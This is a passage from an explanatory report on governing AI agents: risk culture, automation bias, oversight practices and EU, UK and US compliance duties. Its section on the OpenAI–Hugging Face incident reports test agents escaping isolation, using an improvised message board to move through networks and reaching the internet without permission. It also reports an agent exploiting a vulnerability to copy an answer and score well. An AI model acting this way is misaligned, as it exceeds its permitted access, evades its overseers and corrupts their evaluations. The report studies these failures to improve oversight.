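$R$ is the score for turning the framework into work that suits the role, $M$ for mapping who is responsible for what, $V$ for making the work useful to another level of the organisation, and $A$ for connecting it to someone with authority to act. A manager who scores 2 on each of the first three but doesn't reach anyone with that authority gets 0 overall.

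| Responses with full marks | Enterprise executive | Line executive | Middle manager | System owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning the framework into work for the role | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Connection to authority | 30 of 30 | 19 of 30 | 6 of 30 | 3 of 30 |
| Value for governance | 30 of 30 | 18 of 30 | 6 of 30 | 3 of 30 |

In the simulation, people in every role could turn the framework into tasks, but mainly executives could make decisions based on it. Middle managers and system owners often designed sensible monitoring whose results never reached anyone who could pause the system or pay for a correction.

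Fewer responses, 22 of the 120, offered a plausible reduction in risk: 17 for the scoring model and 5 for the copilot. None of the 20 responses to drift in the use of the copilot got full marks for reducing risk, although 7 did for governance value. A company can adjust a scoring model's thresholds, but much of the copilot's risk lay in how staff read and relied on its suggestions, which is harder to see and correct.

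The study is weak evidence about real companies. No employee took part, the scoring rubric has not been validated, and the copilot advised staff without acting on its own. The assigned roles may also partly explain the main result, because a language model told to play a system owner will probably write as someone who lacks the power to stop the system. Simons and Broniatowski caution against concluding that executives reason better. They add that the simulated staff knew unusually well who held which powers, so real employees might find it harder to reach the right person.

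Their advice is still practical. They want guidance on the framework to show, for each activity, which decision it improves, what signal it produces, who interprets that signal, what authority is needed to act and what corrections are available. For the procurement agent, the signal might be a monthly comparison of lost bids by supplier size. An analyst would read it, and if the gap exceeded an agreed limit, the purchasing director would have to change the ranking, suspend the agent or record a reason for doing neither. The director would then send the decision to the analyst and the system owner to carry out.

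## Risk culture

A monthly comparison of lost bids is useful only if the analyst who runs it will give the purchasing director bad news. If the director championed the agent, and the last person to criticise it got a poor annual review, the analyst may spend weeks rechecking the figures or find a reason to dismiss the gap as noise. Neither response breaks a rule, so the analyst's choice depends largely on the company's risk culture, meaning its shared habits in dealing with risk.

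### Origins in nuclear power and banking

Advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency began using the term "safety culture" in their 1986 review of the Chernobyl accident. In 1991 they defined it as the characteristics and attitudes of organisations and individuals that ensure safety issues at nuclear plants get the attention their significance warrants.

Banking supervisors took up a similar idea after the 2008 financial crisis. The Financial Stability Board (FSB, 2014), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, called weak risk culture a root cause of the crisis because it led to compliance failures. Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB framework for assessing risk culture and progress report on enhanced supervision* (2014) lists the areas the FSB wants supervisors to consider, including tone from the top, accountability, effective communication and challenge, and incentives.

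In *A typology of organisational cultures* (2004), the sociologist Ron Westrum sorted organisations by how they handle information. In a "pathological" organisation, people hoard information for power and punish whoever brings bad news. In a "bureaucratic" one, news goes through the proper channel and often doesn't leave the department. In a "generative" one, people look for problems and train one another to report them. An analyst who finds that small suppliers lose bids too often would keep quiet in a pathological organisation. In a bureaucratic one, the analyst would file a report that nobody outside purchasing reads, and in a generative one, somebody would ask to see the quotes.

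Risk culture differs from both written policy and risk tolerance. A company's policy may let any employee stop the procurement agent while everyone understands that nobody does so in the last week of a quarter. Two companies might both accept up to 20,000 euros a year in overpayments, but staff at one report the losses when they reach 15,000 euros, while the board at the other first hears of them at 60,000. A firm can also take large risks deliberately and discuss them frankly.

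Staff morale is also a poor guide to risk culture. A happy team that built the agent together may be reluctant to criticise it, and a team that resents the agent may report every fault.

### Rewards, bad news and near misses

People learn what an organisation values partly from what its leaders measure. Amazon wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week and was closely tracking adoption, the Financial Times reported in *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*. In mid-December 2025, a service of Amazon's cloud division, AWS, was down for 13 hours after engineers let the company's coding agent, Kiro, fix a problem on its own, according to Financial Times reporting summarised in TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. One employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". The engineers had not needed a second person's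 approval, which AWS would normally require, according to The Decoder.

Amazon attributes the outage to misconfigured access controls, which it says can occur with any developer tool, and calls the newspaper's claim of a second AWS incident entirely false. It has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. These accounts don't connect the adoption target to the outage. Still, a company that tracks how often staff use an agent, but not how carefully they check it, gives them a reason to prioritise use over checking.

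People also tend to soften bad news as they report it upward. An engineer finds that the procurement agent misreads one scanned quote in twenty. The team leader mentions "some issues with scans" in a summary, and the director's slide shows the project as on track. Nobody has lied, but the director has no reason to act. A director who occasionally reads the engineers' own notes, or talks to them without the team leader present, is more likely to find out.

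A near miss is an error that somebody catches, or that happens to do no harm. If the agent drafts an order for 300 lamps instead of 30 and the buyer corrects it, the company has lost nothing and can learn from the error. But the buyer may fix the figure and move on, especially if reporting takes ten minutes and leads to questions about the buyer's own work. In US aviation, NASA runs a confidential reporting system, and the regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report promptly. A deployer could similarly promise not to use a report made promptly against the person who made it, unless that person acted deliberately.

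Authority to stop an agent means little if using it damages an employee's career, and the penalty can be informal. For example, if an employee halts an agent over a suspicious order that turns out to be genuine, and colleagues joke about the resulting delay for months, the next person to see a suspicious order will probably wait for more evidence. Managers can counter this by thanking people for reasonable halts, including false alarms.

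### How people come to accept warning signs

*The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, describes how NASA and its contractor gradually came to accept evidence of a dangerous fault before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing its seven crew members. Vaughan calls this process the normalisation of deviance.

The fault was in rubber seals called O-rings, which kept hot gas from escaping through the joints of the booster rockets. The gas was not supposed to damage the seals, but engineers found damage after an early flight. They acknowledged it as a risk, investigated it, and concluded that the safety margin was large enough. Officials then formally accepted the risk, and the next shuttle flew and returned.

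That success became evidence that the decision had been right. Damage that had once surprised engineers was now expected, so when worse damage appeared, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted rather than with the original design. This happened repeatedly over several years. The night before the last launch, the contractor's engineers advised against flying in such cold weather. NASA managers challenged their evidence, and the contractor's managers overruled them.

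In Vaughan's account, most of the people involved followed their procedures, which makes it more unsettling than a story about rule-breakers. An auditor who checked whether NASA had held its reviews and signed its forms would have found much of the process in order.

A person who approves an agent's actions, such as a buyer reviewing its purchase orders, can go through a similar sequence. At first the buyer opens every quote and spends several minutes on each order. After 300 orders without a problem, the buyer checks only the vendor and the total, and approves each order in seconds. The purchasing director sees a short queue and no complaints, and so lets the agent amend existing orders as well as create new ones. One day the agent reads a price per box of ten as a price per lamp and increases a large order accordingly. The buyer approves it in the usual few seconds. Each change was small,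 but nobody compared the final arrangement with what the company had first approved.

The buyer is in one respect worse placed than NASA's engineers, who at least examined the damaged seals. A buyer who has stopped opening quotes may never see the warning signs, and the record will then look better than the agent deserves. If the agent's true error rate is $e$ and the reviewer detects a share $d$ of the errors, then

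$$\text{observed error rate} = e \times d$$

If an agent gets 20 of 1,000 orders wrong, a buyer who detects 40% of errors will find 8. If the buyer starts checking faster and detects only 10%, they will find 2. The observed error rate then falls from 0.8% to 0.2%, although the agent makes as many mistakes as before. If the company responds to that fall by checking less, detection will get worse and the observed rate will fall further. The company could more safely decide whether to widen the agent's permissions by having someone other than the buyer check a sample of past orders against the original quotes.

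### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and to discount information that contradicts it. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people oversee a coding agent. Each of the 36 participants completed six programming tasks with the agent. Its code was correct in two tasks, had a visible fault that made the supplied checks fail in two, and had a silent fault that the checks missed in two. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions, so passing them did not guarantee that the code was correct.

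Participants found and fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent faults that had a usable result. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the fault, they still rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the fault and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't.

Knowledge of the work helped participants resolve silent faults more than familiarity with agents did. Advanced programmers resolved 57% of these faults and beginners 17%, while experience with agentic tools made no detectable difference. The share of faults resolved rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after participants had seen how their earlier code performed. This feedback or practice may explain the rise.

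One result suggests that a visible failure makes people more careful only briefly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent faults that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from just six people, and the study found no overall difference between silent faults before and after a visible failure. If the effect is real, a warning email after an incident won't keep reviewers alert for long.

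The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people used AI suggestions to annotate material. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort, or when they had a more favourable view of AI. Many approval screens also make rejecting harder than approving, since a buyer can approve an order with one click but has to fill in a form to reject it.

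Other studies have found less bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers, on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies of experts doing realistic versions of their own work found much weaker evidence of bias, and all four studies that found none were of such experts. Experienced buyers may therefore do better than the 39% in the coding study. However, they would face hundreds of similar orders, a condition that none of the six-task sessions reproduced.

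Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that long use of AI erodes the skills that oversight requires, and that repeated requests for permission lead to "approval fatigue". They want deployers to train reviewers to recognise fatigue, rotate them and, as IMDA also recommends, keep their skills in use. Their position paper doesn't test these measures, but the coding study's results on skill support keeping skills in use. For example, a company could have its buyers compare some quotes by hand each week before they see the agent's choice.

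### OpenAI and the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, agents escaped their isolated environment during OpenAI's internal tests of its models' hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* explains that the models were working under reduced safeguards and were driven mainly by an internal research model. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which summarises the company's technical report, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems.

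About two months before the breach, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using an improvised message board inside a software repository tool, and other agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to agents using the message board to move through the network. The on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have led to an earlier response.

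This looks like normalisation of deviance, since staff saw forbidden behaviour, judged it tolerable and carried on. But that reading holds only if the on-call staff knew about the earlier observations, which Axios' account doesn't establish. If they didn't know, the weakness was closer to the one Westrum finds in bureaucratic organisations, where one team's knowledge doesn't reach another. People need a fixed standard for stopping in the first case and access to one another's findings in the second.

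Incentives may also have contributed. The New York Times reported on 29 September that two employees had emailed top executives months earlier, worried that nobody was monitoring new models properly during testing. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the passage. Executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible so the models could come out on time, and the employees said the company added no security measures. The Times had seen the messages, but its report does not establish that the measures the employees wanted would have prevented the breach.

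Training had meanwhile rewarded some of the same behaviour in the models. In one example in OpenAI's report, an agent exploited a vulnerability to reach a program it was supposed to recreate, copied the answer and received a positive score that gave no sign of the exploit.

OpenAI's announced response is mostly technical: stricter isolation, less internet access, tighter control of model weights and more monitoring of the models' reasoning. These measures address how the agents got out, but they do less to stop a release date from outweighing an employee's warning, or to help an on-call team that must decide at short notice whether to interrupt a test.

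A dispute over dismissals then made OpenAI's safety culture harder to judge. On 5 October, *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* (Morales, 2026) reported on one departure. Four days later, NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) covered three former employees, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who alleged that OpenAI had fired them on pretexts and punished them for speaking out on safety or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI denies this and says it dismissed them for mishandling sensitive information. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company answered their open letter with an internal memo and a public statement.

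Outsiders can't tell from these accounts who is right, and most of the company's staff may not be able to either. Some staff may decide that raising a concern is risky, even if every dismissal was justified. An employer can reduce this effect by having someone outside the management chain review the dismissal of anyone who recently reported a safety problem.

### Staff doubts about unreleased models

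By November 2026, concern about releases had spread well beyond a few former employees. More than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies told Mills (2026), for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release their most powerful internal models. According to these sources, some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Staff are also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

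Several employees told Mills that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. Researchers and employees with direct knowledge of the models feared that executives would put profit before safety. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back even at a cost. The spokesperson added that Anthropic had delayed early training of a recent model to allow more security work.

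Two dozen anonymous sources can't establish what share of either workforce holds these views, and worried people are more likely to talk to a reporter. As Mills quotes them, the replies describe safety measures but don't address the complaint that executives are out of touch.

Public disagreement can also be a sign of candour. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, wrote that senior people there express more fear in private than in the press. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, publicly agreed with him. This suggests that at least one senior employee felt able to speak, but it doesn't show whether a junior engineer could do the same or whether executives would change a release in response.

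### How companies measure culture

According to the FSB's draft, its guidance grew out of a 2012 recommendation that supervisors explore ways to formally assess risk culture. Assessments usually start with a survey. A deployer might ask whether staff would feel safe stopping the agent and compare the answers across teams. But staff who fear punishment may not trust a promise of anonymity, so the most frightened team can produce reassuring scores. People also misjudge their own habits. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants were about as confident after missing a fault as after resolving one. Their ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative, but mainly when compared with the same person's usual rating, so a manager would learn little from ranking reviewers by how thorough they say they are.

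Interviews can uncover what a questionnaire misses. An interviewer can ask a buyer to describe the last order they rejected and what happened next. However, an interviewer from head office may hear a tidier story than a colleague would. Interviewers also tend to find the culture they expect, particularly after an accident.

Incident reports are easy to count, but the count is hard to interpret. If reports about the procurement agent rise from 8 a month to 24, the agent may be making more errors, or staff may be reporting a larger share of them. Amy Edmondson encountered this problem in a 1996 study of medication errors in eight hospital units. She had expected the better-led units to have fewer errors, but their recorded rates were higher. She concluded that nurses there were more willing to talk about mistakes. A bonus for low incident numbers would have rewarded the units where staff were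 less willing to do so.

A deployer can separate the two explanations by planting known errors. It might add 50 false orders to the approval queue over several months, while blocking them from reaching vendors. If reviewers catch and report 20 of them, they are probably reporting about 40% of all errors, so 8 reports of genuine errors would mean there were roughly 20. This estimate can also mislead if reviewers learn to recognise the planted orders, or if the planted errors are easier to spot than real ones.

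Measuring speed of escalation, the time between noticing a problem and telling someone who can act, encourages prompt warnings but leaves out problems that nobody escalated. The measure can also improve when staff protect themselves by passing on every trivial alert within minutes, which overwhelms the director with messages. The time between the director receiving a warning and making a decision is also worth measuring, because people learn to stop sending warnings when responses are slow.

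### Whether culture is too vague to govern

A sceptic could fairly object that "culture" can be used to explain any disaster afterwards but not to predict one. The FSB's *Guidance on Supervisory Interaction with Financial Institutions on Risk Culture* (2013) notes that people often blame failures of risk culture for the financial crisis and for scandals such as the manipulation of LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate. Such a judgement is easy to make once the losses are known, but the same habits might have been seen as boldness if the bank had made money.

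Some studies measured culture without relying on hindsight. Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014) surveyed workers at nearly all US nuclear power plants and found that plants with better safety culture scores tended to have better safety performance at the time. The evidence on later performance was weaker. A meta-analysis by Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010) found that injuries predicted an organisation's safety climate (what staff say about safety when surveyed) better than climate predicted injuries. Part of the correlation may therefore arise because accidents lower people's opinion of their employer.

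An experiment can avoid that difficulty. Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal (2014) had 128 employees of a large bank toss a coin ten times in private and report the results, with $20 at stake on each toss. Employees who first answered questions about their jobs reported winning 58% of their tosses, compared with 52% for those who answered questions about other things. Thinking about work seemed to make the bankers less honest. But Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo (2019) repeated the experiment with bankers in other regions and did not find the same effect, so the result may be specific to one bank or country.

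This evidence is too weak to justify giving a company a single culture score and holding the board to it. It better supports governing particular practices, such as approval quotas or the time a manager has to answer a warning, because a company can change one and observe what people do. If the buyers catch 20 of 50 planted errors, then 30 of 50 after the company halves their quota, the company has some evidence that the quota was part of the problem. Repeating the test a few months later would help distinguish a lasting change of habit from a brief burst of attention.

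## Legal compliance processes

Even if buyers catch most of the errors planted in orders, the company still has to find out whether it may lawfully use the agent. A compliance process is the repeated procedure an organisation uses to identify its legal duties, meet them and keep proof that it has done so. For an AI agent, the process can have seven steps.

| Step | Question to settle | What goes on file |
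|---|---|---|
| 1. Describe the use | What does the agent do, to whom, with which data and tools, and in which countries? | A short description that the agent's daily users agree is accurate |
| 2. Find the laws | Which laws cover that use, and from what date? | A list of duties, each with its source and start date |
| 3. Determine the legal role | What is the organisation under each law: provider, deployer, employer? | The role, and the facts that support it |
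| 4. Assess impact | Whom could the use harm, and is it still justified? | The assessment and any changes it led to |
| 5. Assign duties | Who will meet each duty, and by when? | A name beside each duty |
| 6. Keep proof | Could the organisation show a regulator what it did? | Notices, test results, logs and decisions |
| 7. Reassess | Has the model, a tool, the purpose or the law changed? | A dated review, even if nothing needed to change |

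A mistake in the first step carries through to the rest. Suppose the purchasing team describes its agent as one that "compares suppliers' quotes". A lawyer would probably conclude that the EU's AI Act imposes few duties, since it does not treat ranking suppliers as a high-risk use. The lawyer would be right, but might not realise that some suppliers are self-employed people trading under their own names. Their quotes contain personal data, so data protection law applies too, and it requires the company to tell them how it uses that data.

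The third step can also go wrong, because each law defines its own roles. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a "controller" decides why and how to use personal data, and a "processor" handles the data on the controller's behalf. A company that screens job applicants with a purchased agent is usually a deployer under the AI Act, a controller under the GDPR and an employer under discrimination law.

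### What a log or a blocked action leaves open

Suppose an agent screens 500 applicants and its log is complete. Every entry shows an authorised user, a permitted tool and a score calculated under the approved settings. The agent has passed 60 of the 200 women and 150 of the 300 men. In the United States, a traditional first check for indirect discrimination compares the two pass rates:

$$\frac{60/200}{150/300} = \frac{0.30}{0.50} = 0.6$$

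A ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign, but it doesn't prove that the screening is unlawful. A court would also consider whether the agent's criteria relate to the job, whether the employer needs them, and whether another method would work as well with less effect on women. The log doesn't contain the answers to these questions, and it may not record the applicants' sex, which is needed to calculate the ratio. The log is still useful as evidence once someone has worked out what the company needs to prove.

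Blocking an agent's action doesn't ensure that the company complies with the law. If a gate holds back a rejection email, the agent has already read and scored the applicant's CV, and that use of personal data may have been unlawful. A block can also cause the company to break the law. People in the EU can ask a company for a copy of the data it holds on them, and the company normally has a month to reply. If a gate stops the agent from sending personal data outside the company, the company could miss that deadline.

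### The AI Act's amended dates

The AI Act's heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses in areas such as employment, education, credit and law enforcement. Dhiman reports the criticism that a system's category depends mainly on whether its intended purpose is on this list, and much less on how likely or severe the harm would be in a particular setting. An advantage of the list is that a company can check it quickly.

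Most duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The technical standards and national authorities were not ready, so the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) confirms that the postponement covers employment uses.

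Other parts of the Act already apply. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* notes that the amendment did not suspend the bans or the rules on general-purpose models, and that transparency duties generally began on 2 August 2026. One existing ban, in force since February 2025, covers systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidelines extend it to recruitment, so a company that wants an agent to judge how nervous applicants look on video can't wait until December 2027 to consider the law.

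The amendment also weakened the "AI literacy" duty, which applies to every deployer, whatever the risk. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff had enough knowledge to use AI sensibly. They now must take measures to help staff develop this knowledge, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

A high-risk system that was in lawful use before the new date is also exempt from most of the Act until its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. This exemption suits agents less well than machines that stay the same for ten years, because a supplier may replace the model behind an agent several times a year. Each time, the deployer will have to assess whether the change is significant enough to end the exemption.

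### Article 26: the deployer's duties

Article 26 sets out what the deployer of a high-risk system has to do. For a company that screens applicants, the main duties are:

- use the system according to the provider's instructions;
- give human oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to carry it out;
- make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose;
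- monitor the system, and suspend its use and tell the provider and the authorities if it may present a risk;
- keep the logs under its control for at least six months;
- tell workers and their representatives before using the system in the workplace;
- tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to make decisions about them, or to help make them.

Software can store the logs and send the notices. But a junior recruiter who has to approve 200 rejections an hour would not have the support that Article 26 requires, however well the approval screen works. A breach can lead to a fine of up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller companies.

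Article 26 doesn't require deployers to test for bias themselves, and testing can require sensitive data that they don't hold. The amendment now lets deployers use sensitive data, such as data on ethnicity or health, to detect and correct bias if this is strictly necessary and they meet conditions on security, access and deletion. The European Union states that this permission creates no obligation to look for bias. An employer could therefore follow Article 26 and still not know whether its agent disproportionately rejects minority applicants, which discrimination law may forbid.

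### Two impact assessments

Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires some deployers of high-risk systems to complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before first use. The requirement covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers that use AI to assess people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. A city council that uses a high-risk system to screen applicants for its own jobs would need to do the assessment, but a furniture company doing the same normally would not.

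The assessment describes:

- the process in which the deployer will use the system;
- how long and how often it will do so;
- which groups of people the use is likely to affect;
- the specific harms they may suffer;
- how people will oversee the system;
- what the deployer will do if the harms occur, including how it will handle complaints.

The deployer must send the assessment's results to the authority that supervises AI products and update the assessment when the facts change. The amendment requires the EU's AI Office to provide a questionnaire to simplify the task.

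The GDPR's requirement for a data protection impact assessment covers many more companies and already applies. A controller must carry out the assessment before using personal data in a way likely to create a high risk to people. One example in the GDPR is a systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Using an agent to screen applicants will usually qualify.

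The controller begins this assessment by describing what it will do with the data and why, then considers whether it needs to use the data that way. For example, if a short skills test would identify suitable applicants just as well, it would be hard to justify letting an agent read their social media posts. Next, the controller sets out the risks to applicants and the measures that will reduce them. If a high risk remains after those measures, it has to consult the data protection authority before processing the data. It also has to seek advice from its data protection officer, if it has one, and review the assessment when the risk changes.

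A deployer that needs both documents can reuse work, because the amended Article 27 lets it cross-refer to the relevant parts of the data protection assessment or copy them in. Some questions will still need separate answers. For example, an assessment that concentrates on data security may confirm that the company stores interview recordings safely but miss that the agent scores an applicant with a speech impairment poorly.

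Agents make the description harder to write because they can choose their own sources. *ICO report agentic AI opportunities and risks*, a post by the compliance company NAVEX, quotes the UK regulator's advice to specify a purpose for each stage of an agent's processing. Suppose an agent screening job applicants can search the company's old correspondence, finds that one applicant complained about a sofa in 2024, and lowers her score. The company kept her letter to resolve the complaint, so using it to assess her job application is a new purpose that the company would have to justify. Nobody could learn of this new use from a description that reads only "reviews applications".

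### Reporting incidents to the authorities

Some mistakes by agents start a legal deadline. Under the GDPR, a controller has 72 hours from becoming aware of a personal data breach to notify the supervisory authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, the controller must also tell the people affected. A personal data breach is a failure of security that leads to the loss, alteration or disclosure of personal data, or to unauthorised access to it. An agent that emails an applicant's medical note to the wrong person has probably caused one. An agent that deletes a customer database, as the coding agent at PocketOS did, has probably caused one too if the database contains personal data that the GDPR protects. An unfair score is not a personal data breach, though it may break other rules.

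The AI Act adds a second reporting route for high-risk systems. A deployer that identifies a serious incident has to tell the provider immediately, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, and infringements of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination in hiring could qualify. The provider normally has up to 15 days after becoming aware of the incident to report it, and less time for a death or a widespread infringement.

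Meeting these deadlines depends on staff reporting what they know. A recruiter who sees the agent send a file to the wrong address may treat it as a typing error and just apologise to the recipient. The company needs to tell recruiters in advance, in plain language, which mistakes they must report to the privacy team the same day.

### The UK regulator's enquiries

On 8 October 2026, the Information Commission's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, announced that it had made enquiries with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute about recent testing and deployment of agents. The statement, reported in DIGIT's *ICO Secures Better Data Protection from AI Developers* (2026), refers to agents that reportedly bypassed protections, used unauthorised communication channels and entered outside systems such as Hugging Face. Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology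 regulation, said that an agent's autonomy is "not an excuse for poor compliance".

The statement also listed ten developers of foundation models (the large models on which many AI products run) that had changed their data protection practices or promised to. Neely (2026) cautions in *AI agents* that these enquiries and commitments involved no penalties and no finding that anyone broke the law. The ICO acknowledged in the statement that current methods of training foundation models make it technically difficult to comply with UK data protection law, and said it was raising the law's limits with the government.

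The same day, the ICO opened a call for evidence on agents, which closed on 20 November. The 37-page document sets out how the regulator currently interprets the law on six themes: security, transparency, accountability, automated decisions, fairness and purpose, and lawful processing. The document is not binding, but the responses will inform a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, which the ICO will take into account when it enforces the law, according to *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026).

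The UK ICO's questions to AI agent builders give deployers an idea of what the regulator may later expect. Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20*, counts 30 requests for evidence. Eight concern transparency, including summaries of what an agent did and whose data it used. The regulator also asks what developers should tell deployers so that deployers can work out who is controller and who is processor, and it asks for real examples of how companies judged whether a new purpose for using data was compatible with the original one. Separate survey questions cover whether legal uncertainty has delayed or stopped any deployments.

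A deployer could answer the same questions for its own agents before the code arrives. It should also separate the ICO's legal positions from the ICO's speculation. When the ICO published its earlier report on agents in January 2026, it warned readers in *Next steps* not to treat the report as guidance or as an account of what the regulator expects.

### Minimum practices for US federal agencies

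The United States has no general federal law like the AI Act, but the White House sets rules for the government's own use of AI. Memorandum M-25-21, which the Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025, defines AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. An AI agent would meet that definition if a federal agency rejected job applicants mainly because of the agent's scores.

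For high-impact AI, an agency has to follow seven minimum practices:

1. test the system before deployment;
2. complete an impact assessment;
3. monitor the system's performance and any harmful effects;
4. train the people who operate it;
5. provide human oversight and a way to intervene;
6. offer remedies or appeals to the people it affects;
7. consult users and the public, and use what they say.

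The impact assessment covers the purpose and expected benefit, the quality of the data, the likely effects, the costs and a schedule for reassessment. It also needs an independent review, and a named official has to accept the risk. Agencies had a year, until April 2026, to document that they followed the practices, and they have to stop using a high-impact system that doesn't comply.

An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice if following it would increase risk overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. The agency must record the waiver, report it to the Office of Management and Budget and publish a summary. These rules are stricter than a voluntary framework, but an official of the agency that wants to use the system still decides whether to grant the waiver.

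The memorandum doesn't bind private companies, but it can affect those that sell to the government. An agency can't test a supplier's agent or assess the agent's data without the supplier's help, so it has a reason to require that help in the contract.

### California and Colorado

California has two sets of rules that matter for hiring. The state's Civil Rights Council issued the first set, which took effect on 1 October 2025. These rules confirm that California's employment discrimination law applies when an employer uses an automated system to make a decision or help a person make one. Employers have to keep the related records for four years. If an applicant sues, a court can consider whether the employer tested the system for bias, how good the test was and what the employer did about the results.

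The second set comes from the state's privacy agency and covers larger businesses and those that handle a lot of personal data. It applies when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in significant decisions, such as those about jobs, housing, credit and health care. Businesses must tell people beforehand, explain on request how the technology was involved and, unless an exception applies, offer a way to opt out. Those already using such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

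A business is exempt from these duties if the decision involves a person who knows how to interpret the output, considers it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the outcome. A log entry with a recruiter's name and the time of a click would establish, at most, that somebody had the authority. The business would need other evidence that the recruiter understood the score and considered other relevant information.

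California's privacy rules also require a risk assessment, which the business must review at least every three years and update within 45 days of a material change. If the business was using the technology before 2026 and still uses it, the first assessment is due by the end of 2027.

A list of legal duties needs dates because the law can change, as it did in Colorado. The state's 2024 AI Act required deployers to run a risk management programme, complete impact assessments and notify people about consequential decisions. The legislature postponed the start from February to June 2026. Dhiman reports that the state then repealed and replaced the act during 2026. A company that had copied the original duties into its compliance software could have marked them all complete under a repealed law. It has to return to the second step and check in the new text which decisions are covered, which duties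 survive and when they begin.

### What a contract can divide

A deployer often can't meet its legal duties alone. It may need the provider's test results for an impact assessment, logs for an investigation and a warning before the model changes. A contract can require the provider to supply all of these and to help with incidents within a fixed number of hours. It can also set out who bears any losses. In an indemnity clause, for example, the provider promises to cover the deployer's losses if the agent has a particular defect.

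A contract can't transfer a duty that the law assigns by role. A deployer can pay its provider to keep the logs, but under Article 26 of the EU AI Act the deployer is still responsible for the logs under its control. A company that decides for itself what to do with the data isn't a processor, even if the contract calls it one. Under the GDPR, someone who suffers harm can claim full compensation from any controller or processor responsible for it, and that company can then recover a share from the others responsible. An indemnity from the provider covers the deployer only up to the amount the provider can pay.

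People affected by an AI agent usually have no contract with its provider. *Mobley v. Workday*, a case in a federal court in California, concerns whether a company that sells hiring software can still be liable to job applicants. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and got none of them. In 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers, alleging that its screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability.

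Workday replied that it only supplied software and that the employers made the decisions. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin rejected Mobley's argument that Workday was an employment agency, but let him proceed on the theory that the company was the employers' "agent", in the older sense of someone to whom another person delegates authority. She found that Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers delegated to Workday the traditional task of rejecting applicants. Lin distinguished this from supplying a spreadsheet that an employer uses to apply its own filters. One of Mobley's rejections arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied, which suggested that no person had reviewed his application.

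In May 2025, Lin gave preliminary approval for the age claim to go ahead as a collective action, which lets other applicants aged 40 or over join. That July, she extended it to applicants whom employers had assessed with HiredScore, a product Workday had bought. These rulings were about which claims could proceed and who could join them, not whether the software discriminates.

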